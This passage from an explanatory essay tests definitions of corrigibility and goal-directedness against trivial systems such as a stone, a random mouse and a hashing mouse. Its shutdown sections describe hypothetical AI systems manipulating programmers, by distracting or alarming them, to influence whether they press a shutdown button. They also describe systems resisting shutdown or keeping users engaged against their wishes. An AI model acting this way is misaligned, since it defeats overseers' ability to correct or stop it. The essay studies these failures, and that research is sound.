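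5. Otherwise, the system maximises its normal utility function, which describes the task.

A function could assign 1 if the system and everything it has built are off at the end, and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether anyone pressed the button. A system with this function switches itself off at the first opportunity. It meets the first four conditions and fails only the fifth.

The fifth condition also makes the problem hard. Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and shutting down is worth *c* if somebody does. The programmers press it half the time if left alone. The system can give up 1 unit of the task's value to distract them, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or to alarm them, which raises it to 90%.

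| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Distract them | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Alarm them | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

The system does best by distracting them if *c* is below 7.75 and by alarming them if *c* is above 10.25. It leaves them alone only when *c* is between these values. As manipulation gets easier, this range shrinks towards 10, the value of the task. A stone can neither distract nor alarm anyone, so it behaves perfectly for every value of *c*.

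Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown so that the system's expected utility is the same whether or not someone presses the button. The system then never gives up utility to influence whether the programmers press it, but they prove that it also never gives up utility to remain controllable. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that ignores shutdown commands has a task utility of 100, and software that obeys them has 99.9. The system chooses the first, even if the shutdown function assigns −1,000,000 to machines that keep running, because the adjustment cancels the penalty.

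The method can make the system press its own button. In an example from the paper, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5. The system can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It evaluates its options as if the button is never pressed, and with the arm built, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. It therefore values building the arm at 10.

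The stone passes the tests that this much more sophisticated system fails, but this is a weak objection to the five conditions. Soares and colleagues write that simple systems are easy to switch off, and that problems arise only when a system is intelligent enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating people. They found no utility function that meets all five conditions, and they see a tension between the fourth and fifth.

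### A system that is always off

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a behavioural definition that they call shutdown instructability. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window when the user tells it to stop. A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the user asks it to shut down, it does so with probability 1. This includes requests that the user would not normally make.
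- **Vigilance.** The user asks for shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the user with an expected utility of at least 0, which represents a neutral outcome. This stops a system from making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that every system that meets these conditions has an expected utility of at least 0 for the user.

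A chatbot that is always off is obedient, because it is off whenever the user asks it to be. Letting it "continue" is the same as shutting it down, so there is never a situation in which the user ought to ask, and the vigilance condition holds even if the user is asleep. If a silent chatbot does no harm, the caution condition holds too, so the chatbot is shutdown instructable. Its expected utility of 0 just satisfies the theorem.

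A system that is always off also passes a related test, non-obstruction, which requires a system to leave people at least as well off as shutdown would, even if their values change. The system passes because it leaves people exactly as well off as shutdown would, whatever they value.

Carey and Everitt note that 0 can represent whatever level of utility we require. If we set it above what a silent chatbot provides, the silent chatbot would fail the caution condition, but so would any useful chatbot whose benefits disappear when someone switches it off. Caution is supposed to ensure that switching a system off is acceptable, so it can't also require the system to be worth keeping on.

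One of their theorems does exclude the silent chatbot, because it assumes that the system's probability of shutting down is less than 1. This assumption is very weak, since a chatbot that stayed on for one conversation in a million would satisfy it.

The proposed algorithm handles usefulness better. It picks the policy that does best on a separate objective, out of those that meet the three conditions. In the paper's example, a chatbot that obeys requests and doesn't manipulate the user has an expected utility of ½, and shutdown has 0. If the objective is the user's benefit, the algorithm picks the obedient chatbot over the silent one. It would pick the silent one if nothing else met the conditions.

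The algorithm is hard to apply because checking vigilance and caution exactly requires knowing the user's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who knew this function could simply build a system to maximise it.

### Requiring the system to give people control

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes designing AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms, who developed the idea, describes a corrigible agent as one that robustly acts to let its principal freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions.

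The stone fails because it does nothing to empower anyone. It would pass a slightly different definition based only on how much control the principal ends up with, since a stone does nothing to stop people from altering it. To exclude the stone, a tester has to measure how much control the system adds compared with having no system.

Harms also tried to measure this with a formula. In a simplified version, two preferences, A and B, are drawn at random. B is taken to be what the principal really wants, but outcomes are valued by A. The score is the value of the outcome if the principal asks for A, minus the value if the principal asks for B, averaged over all the draws.

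In an invented example, the principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and getting the right drink is worth 1. A machine that brings whatever the principal asks for scores 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they are the same, because the two terms then cancel. Its average score is ½. A stone brings nothing and scores 0, so the formula seems to pass this test.

But suppose a machine can tell what the principal really wants. It brings the requested drink if the request doesn't match what the principal wants, and causes a disaster worth −10 to everyone if it does. The machine gets 1 − (−10) = 11 when A and B differ, and the terms cancel again when they are the same. Its average score is 5.5, eleven times the obedient machine's. Real people mostly ask for what they want, so this machine would nearly always cause the disaster.

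Harms found this kind of fault while working on a toy problem and withdrew the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary example. Testing the formula on the stone could not have revealed the fault, because it appears only in systems that can do harm.

### Neutrality and usefulness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues use two scores to assess whether a useful agent will also accept shutdown. They want to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs but pursue their goals well whatever a run's length. They hope such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

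Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its runs over the possible lengths. It is the entropy, in bits, of the run lengths, so with two possible lengths it ranges from 0, if the agent always produces the same one, to 1, if both are equally likely. Usefulness is the fraction of the achievable reward that the agent collects in runs of each length, averaged over the lengths it produces.

Suppose a mouse can press a lever that makes its run longer. It then opens one of four doors. The cheese is equally likely to be behind any of them, and the mouse can see which one.

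| System | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses the lever, then takes the cheese | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for the lever, then takes the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Uniformly random | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always presses the lever, then opens the first door | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stone | 0 | 0 |

The random mouse gets the maximum neutrality score without having any attitude towards shutdown, so neutrality isn't enough. Only the usefulness score distinguishes it from the mouse that Thornley and colleagues would like to train. Usefulness isn't enough either, since a mouse that always delays shutdown can get a perfect usefulness score.

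Averaging the two scores would not work well because randomness would make up for incompetence. The random mouse would get 0.625, more than the 0.5 for the skilled mouse that always presses the lever. A tester should require a high score on both.

Unlike most of the corrigibility conditions, neutrality excludes the stone, because all the stone's runs are the same length. The random mouse also scores lower if the lever is hard to reach. If it has to make two correct turns by chance to reach the lever, and always presses it once there, the probability of a long run is ¼ and its neutrality is 0.81. With three turns, the probability is ⅛ and its neutrality is 0.54. In a large maze, a random mouse would probably do badly on both scores.

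Neither score directly measures what matters most for safety. The neutral mouse still presses the lever half the time, and we would also want to know whether it would give up any cheese to press it.

### May a safety condition admit a stone?

A safety condition can admit a stone without being vacuous, provided it excludes dangerous systems, just as a speed limit permits parked cars but still forbids driving too fast. Adding a usefulness requirement would make the condition harder to interpret, since a system could then fail for being either dangerous or merely unhelpful. It seems better to require usefulness separately, as Carey and Everitt do in their algorithm and Thornley and colleagues do with their second score.

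This reply works only if some system can meet both requirements. A theorem that every system satisfying a condition is safe could be true because only stones satisfy it. Soares and colleagues' five conditions illustrate the risk. A system that always switches itself off easily meets four of them, and nobody had found a utility function that meets all five. Anyone who proposes a safety condition should therefore provide a positive control, a system that does something useful and still meets the condition.

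Harms would object to building a system with two separate goals, one for being useful and one for being corrigible. He expects the useful goal to give the system reasons to resist correction, which might eventually outweigh the goal of being corrigible. In his proposal, the system is useful because carrying out its principal's requests is part of empowering the principal. His objection applies to the system's design, so one can still test usefulness separately without making it a separate goal.

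The stone's safety also depends on what it replaces. Carey and Everitt point out that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. A stone in that system's place would never resist an engineer, but the power would still go out because a stone can't run the network.

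## Empty definitions that pass all four tests, and stronger checks

A mouse with four moves and ten observations has 1,048,576 possible deterministic policies, only four of which are constant. A definition that excludes just those four admits the other 1,048,572.

The other tests rule out very few of the 1,048,576 policies, so a definition can get all four verdicts right and still be close to empty. The coin-tossing mouse isn't one of the 1,048,576 because its policy isn't deterministic, and the stone isn't because it has a different set of actions. Banning lookup tables doesn't rule out any behaviour, because a mouse could calculate every entry instead of looking it up. For any table with ten entries, some polynomial of degree nine or less takes the right value at each observation.

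### Responsive policies with no evident goal

In the invented supervision session, a mouse visited 1,000 numbered rooms, saw the room number and the side the cheese was on, and moved left or right. Once the student had ruled out ties, the second draft still wrongly accepted the always-left mouse and the stone. Suppose the student had simply patched it. A system is now an agent if its policy maximises some utility function, under four conditions:

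- **No ties.** The policy does strictly better than every other available policy.
- **Simplicity.** A program shorter than 500 bits can compute the utility function.
- **Choice.** The system has at least two possible actions.
- **Variety.** The policy isn't constant.

This definition accepts the cheese-seeking mouse and rejects every system in the battery, although it rejects the coin-filled table only almost certainly. It also accepts a mouse that hashes its observations. A hash function is a short calculation that always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs follow no obvious pattern.

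For the mouse with ten observations, one simple hash cubes the observation's number, takes the remainder after dividing by 11, and then takes the remainder of that after dividing by 4. If 0 means up, 1 down, 2 left and 3 right, the moves for observations 1 to 10 are down, up, down, down, up, right, left, left, right, left. The mouse responds to what it sees and always makes the same move for the same observation, but it has no evident goal.

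With a larger prime number in place of 11, the same short program covers a million observations, while an arbitrary table for them would need two million bits. *Goals and short descriptions*, the post where Campolo set out his proposal, treats this kind of compression as a sign of goal-directed behaviour, but the hashing mouse's behaviour can be compressed this way and is not goal-directed.

Requiring a simple utility function doesn't help, because every simple policy maximizes some simple reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a few instructions to a program for a policy is enough to compute a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise.

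If those instructions take 50 bits, the patched definition accepts every non-constant policy whose program is shorter than 450 bits. A program of that size might store 400 arbitrary moves and repeat them from room to room, which already gives about 2⁴⁰⁰ policies.

One remedy is to require the goal to be much simpler than the policy. Vanessa Kosoy's definition does roughly this, by requiring that any policy that does at least as well as the system's be much more complex than the goal and the system's beliefs combined. The hashing mouse fails this check because the goal that fits it is as complex as its policy.

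Kosoy's version counts computing time and memory as well as description length, because with description length alone even a perfect chess player would fail. "Find the best policy for this goal" describes the policy and is only slightly longer than the goal, so if a computer can carry it out, the policy isn't much more complex than the goal. Counting time and memory changes this for chess, whose rules fit on a page but which probably takes an enormous search or an enormous store of knowledge to play perfectly. The cheese-seeking mouse still fails, since moving towards cheese is about as simple as wanting it. That may be acceptable to Kosoy, who was defining goal-directed *intelligence*, but it is awkward for anyone who chose the mouse as a positive control.

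Hashing can also serve a purpose, as when web servers hash incoming requests to spread them evenly over several machines, which they often do. So a tester should probably say only that the hashing mouse has no goal involving cheese.

### Varied moves that ignore everything

A mouse that goes left in odd-numbered rooms and right in even-numbered ones also passes the patched definition. It visits the rooms in order, so it makes a fixed sequence of moves without responding to the cheese. The variety condition excludes only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that depend on the room number alone.

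Checking whether moves correlate with observations can also mislead. If the cheese happens to be on the left in every odd room and on the right in every even one, the alternating mouse gets all of it, and its moves match the cheese's position perfectly. If the tester then moves the cheese to the other side of every room, the alternating mouse gets none, while the cheese-seeker still gets all of it. So the tester has to change the observation while keeping the room the same, or at least place the cheese at random.

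Banning fixed sequences altogether would be a mistake, because people sometimes follow them for a reason, as when someone enters a four-digit code to open a lock. If only one code works, the person's MEG score for the goal of opening the lock is 4 ln 10 = 9.21, the maximum.

### Worlds that record the system's actions

A rule against goals about a system's own actions fails if those actions leave a record in the world. In the student's rooms, the cheese and its starting side were enough to show which way the mouse had gone.

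Suppose a mouse always makes the same ten moves along a line in the same order, five one-step moves left and five right, so it finishes where it started. On a hard floor, with its final position as the target, 252 different sequences end in the same place. The best goal-based prediction spreads its probability evenly over those 252 sequences, and the score is 10 ln 2 − ln 252 = 1.40.

On sand, each move leaves a print that points left or right. The prints form one of 1,024 patterns, one for each sequence of moves, and a utility function can reward exactly the pattern that this mouse leaves. With the prints as the target, the mouse's score is 10 ln 2 = 6.93, the maximum. The mouse made the same moves both times. If the sand also showed what the mouse had observed before each move, every deterministic policy would get the maximum.

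Such records are common. A software agent's commands usually end up in a log file, which is part of the world outside the agent. If the laws of physics can be run backwards, a complete description of the present determines the past, so any sufficiently detailed description of the world includes such a record. The tester therefore has to choose coarser targets, which raises again the question of how finely to describe a goal.

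### Focus, and how much training to require

Adam Shimi wanted a measure that doesn't confuse having a goal with being good at achieving it. AlphaGo consistently loses to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it is still trying to win. In a 2020 post, *Focus*, he proposed to measure how hard a system is trying:

1. Take a goal, which is a set of states, and define a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere.
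2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce for this reward, including those from the early stages of training.
3. Measure the distance from the system's policy to the nearest policy in the collection, for example by counting the situations in which they act differently. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

Including half-trained policies in the collection lets a weak player count as focused. But Shimi noticed that if training may start from any policy and use no resources, the collection contains every policy, so every system has maximal focus on every goal.

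He suggested a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state at least once. To see how much depends on the minimum, suppose a mouse has ten observations and four moves, with one best move for each observation. Training can start from any policy, and it corrects the move for one observation at a time, in any order.

| Observations that training must visit | Policies with maximal focus | Share of all policies |
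|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 1 | 989,527 | 94% |
| 4 | 235,012 | 22% |
| 7 | 3,676 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0001% |

If no move is the best one for more than three observations, requiring four visits prevents every constant policy from getting maximal focus. A tester who tried only that setting could easily miss that more than a fifth of all policies still get the top score. Requiring ten visits leaves only the perfect policy with the top score, which restores the link between focus and competence that Shimi wanted to break.

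Commenters found the same difficulty in realistic cases. Joe Collman pointed out that anyone who had visited every state in Go would be extremely capable, so the condition was too strict. If training updates many states at once through an approximation, the condition isn't strict enough. Rohin Shah imagined someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every state would already have known the fruit was bitter, so the person would count as less focused. Shah also expected "all possible" training methods to include pathological ones, such as a method that outputs one specific policy for one specific goal and trains normally for every other goal. Shimi came to doubt his condition and said he had no decent alternative yet.

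The choice of goal is another free parameter. Every policy is maximally focused on the set of all states, and adding states to a goal never lowers focus. Collman didn't want to say that a system focused on fetching him bananas was also maximally focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi proposed giving easy goals less weight. Collman preferred to test the system in many environments and take its lowest score. One environment might contain no bananas and a chessboard with a winning move available, and a system that pursued only bananas would ignore the move.

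### Nearly identical policies with very different scores

MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG can give arbitrarily different scores to two almost identical policies, such as two that differ in the starting state and so spend their time in different places.

Suppose an entrance leads to a left wing and a right wing, each with 100 rooms, and every room has cheese on a random side. Two mice both always take the cheese in the left wing and choose a side by coin toss in the right wing. They differ only at the entrance, where the first turns left and the second turns right. Each room has two possible cheese positions, so their policies agree in 400 of 401 situations. When the goal is the amount of cheese eaten, the first mouse scores 100 ln 2 = 69.3 and the second scores 0. The gap would grow without limit as the wings got longer.

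Both scores correctly describe what the mice do from the entrance. They mislead only someone who treats the score as a lasting property of the mouse, since the second mouse would take all the cheese if carried into the left wing. If the tester instead chooses each mouse's wing by tossing a coin, both mice score 13.1. That is well below half of 69.3, because MEG uses a single level of competence to predict both the perfect moves and the random ones.

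The battery can't reveal this because none of its systems pursues a goal in one place but not another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that predict behaviour only in familiar conditions.

Measures that require exact optimality can be just as sensitive, since a single wrong entry may mean a policy is no longer optimal for any relevant reward. Xu and Rivera recognise that real systems will never be exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward, so they propose sampling policies that come within some margin of the best.

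### Clauses written for one test system

People who know which four systems a supervisor will ask about can add a clause to their definition for each one. Lakatos would have called this monster-barring. Such clauses usually fail on systems that differ only slightly from those four.

| Clause | A close relative that it admits |
|---|---|
| The policy isn't constant | A mouse that goes left for nine observations and right for the tenth |
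| The policy isn't uniformly random | A mouse that goes left with probability 0.51, whatever it sees |
| The system isn't a lookup table | A mouse that calculates the entries with a polynomial |
| The system has at least two actions | A stone with a second button that does nothing |

With ten observations and four moves, 120 policies differ from a constant policy in their response to exactly one observation. A score can handle some systems that are almost constant or almost random better than a yes-or-no clause can. For example, the mouse with the slightly unfair coin has a MEG score of only 0.0002 towards its own moves, which correctly places it very close to the fair coin-tosser.

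### Positive controls

Each added clause makes a definition more likely to exclude systems that the author meant to accept, and a battery made up mostly of negative examples won't reveal this error. The cheese-seeking mouse is too easy a test to be the only positive control, as the student found when a definition that mentioned cheese passed. Three other systems catch different mistakes.

**A thermostat** can reveal that a definition requires planning or foresight, which is a fault if the author meant to include simple feedback. Researchers disagree about whether thermostats are agents, but McGregor and colleagues argue that a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if it isn't one. A tester who can't decide can compare the thermostat with a timer that heats the house from six to eight every morning. The thermostat should probably score higher, because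 only it responds to a cold night.

**A maze solver that keeps its right hand on the wall**, like the left-handed one in Altair's example, exposes definitions that are too strict because they require a world model or an optimal path. Shah considers such a system at least somewhat goal-directed, although he finds it hard to see a model in it. If the solver starts beside an isolated block of wall, it circles the block for ever. A tester can compare it with a fixed list of turns that happens to lead out of one particular maze.

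**A weak chess player** is a useful test for definitions that require success. Someone who loses every game may still be trying to win, unlike someone who picks legal moves at random. Suppose each move is a choice between a better and a worse option, and the weak player picks the better one 60% of the time. The MEG score is 0.02 per move, about 3% of the maximum, so a threshold set to exclude random noise could easily exclude this player too. But the evidence accumulates over many moves. After 100, the total score is 2.0, which means the moves are typically about seven times as probable under the goal as under random guessing.

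Shimi acknowledges that play can be so bad that nobody could tell whether the player is trying. A commenter on *Focus* described a way to predict weak players without admitting every policy. The model player searches for a plan until a fixed budget runs out, then follows the most promising partial plan. This separates effort (the size of the budget) from skill (how well the player judges what is promising).

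### Trying to prove that everything qualifies

Many definitions require only that some suitable goal, belief or planning method exists, so whoever applies the definition can choose one after seeing the system. A tester can therefore take an arbitrary system and try to encode its entire policy in whichever of these the definition leaves open. Shah's construction encodes the policy in the utility function, and the theorem by McGregor and colleagues encodes it in the environment that the system supposedly believes in.

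Armstrong and Mindermann study how to infer what people want from what they do, given that people often make mistakes. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. The definition "it does what some planner would do with some reward" therefore excludes no deterministic system.

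They then ask whether preferring the simplest combination would help. Three empty combinations fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for following the policy;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for following the policy.

Each empty combination of planner and reward is only slightly longer than the policy itself. No combination can be much shorter than the policy, because anyone who has the planner and reward can compute the policy from them. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the empty combinations. It also can't determine whether a system is seeking something or trying to avoid it. A mouse that loves cheese and always makes the best move behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always makes the worst move,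 and the two descriptions are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply.

If the attempt to prove that everything qualifies fails, the step where it fails often points to a system that the definition excludes. One such system refutes the claim, but that system could be as simple as a stone, so it is more useful to check how much else the definition excludes.

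### Estimating the share of policies that qualify

In a small world, a computer can check every policy, even if there are a million. In a larger world, the tester can check a random sample instead. If none of 1,000 random policies qualifies, the share of all policies that qualify is probably below 0.3%.

A definition that accepts only a small share of policies can still be a bad one. The patched definition accepts at least 2⁴⁰⁰ policies with no evident goal, but random sampling would almost never find one because there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ policies in total. The tester should also sample from short programs and trained systems, where hashes and fixed sequences are much more common.

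Some scores limit how many policies can score highly. For example, the ratio that Xu and Rivera use divides a policy's probability under random rewards by its probability under uniform policy sampling. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of this ratio over all policies is 1, and at most a tenth of the policies can score 10 or more. In the earlier example of the mouse with two rooms, the scores of 0, 1.17, 1.42 and 1.42 average 1, allowing for rounding.

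The ratio is hard to calculate directly because it involves every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera estimate it by tossing a coin to decide which of the two methods produces each policy, then training a classifier to predict which method was used. If the classifier gives a probability *P* that a policy came from a reward, the score is *P*/(1 − *P*), so a probability of 0.8 means a score of 4. Very goal-directed policies are hard to score accurately, because raising *P* from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the score from 999 to 9,999. Xu and Rivera suggest adding methods of intermediate goal-directedness between the original two and multiplying the ratios between neighbouring methods.

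### Searching for counterexamples

An exhaustive search can find rare failures that random sampling misses. With ten observations and four moves, each deterministic policy has 30 neighbours that differ from it in the move for one observation, so there are 15,728,640 such pairs. A computer can score every pair and list those with the largest differences in score. This search would quickly find jumps like the one between the two mice at the entrance.

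The tester can also search through hashes, fixed sequences and other recipes that don't refer to any goal for the highest score, and train systems on known goals and look for the lowest. Somebody still has to judge the results, because a policy that looks aimless may serve a goal that the tester hadn't thought of, as with the web server.

### Deleting each clause

Engineers who verify hardware and software have a well-developed method for a similar problem. In model checking, a program checks whether a model of a system satisfies a formal property, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". If nothing in the model can ever send a request, the property holds trivially, and the engineers learn nothing about replies.

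Vacuity detection looks for properties that hold and would still hold if they were stricter, as Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, explain. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties, which Kupferman and Vardi extended to more expressive languages and a finer examination of each formula. For the property about requests, the check works like this:

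1. Confirm that the model satisfies the property.
2. Replace one part with something that makes the property as strict as possible. "Gets a reply" becomes "is followed by something impossible".
3. Run the model checker again. The stricter property can hold only if there are no requests.
4. If it holds, the replies played no part in the original result. Repeat this for the other parts.

Replacing "after every request" with "at every moment" tests the other half. If the system passes, it keeps replying whether or not anyone has asked, much like a constant policy. Purandare and Somenzi note that vacuous results often reveal problems in the model, its environment or the property itself.

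A definition of agency isn't meant to describe a single system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the closest problem in verification, detecting vacuity in a specification before there is a system to check it against. For a definition, a tester can use the battery and the positive controls in place of the model, delete one clause at a time, and see whether any verdict changes. Unlike the changes made in model checking, each deletion loosens the definition, so the tester looks for anything the looser version newly admits.

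The patched definition gives these verdicts, where "no" for the coin-filled table means "almost certainly no":

| Deleted condition | Always left | Coin-tossing | Coin-filled table | Stone | Cheese-seeker | Hashing mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| No ties | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Simplicity | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Choice | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
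| Variety | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Deleting the choice condition changes no results. The student added it to exclude the stone, but a system with only one action has a constant policy, so the variety condition already excludes every system that the choice condition would. In other cases, a row may stay unchanged only because the test set lacks a system that the deleted clause alone would exclude, so the tester should try to construct one before dropping the clause.

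Deleting the variety condition changes only the verdict on the always-left mouse, which suggests that the student wrote the condition just to exclude that mouse. A good way to check is to test the full definition on a mouse that goes left in every room except the five-hundredth, and the definition accepts it.

The last column never changes, because no condition excludes the hashing mouse. Deleting clauses can show which ones are unnecessary, but the tester discovers that a clause is missing only by adding the hashing mouse to the table and expecting a "no".
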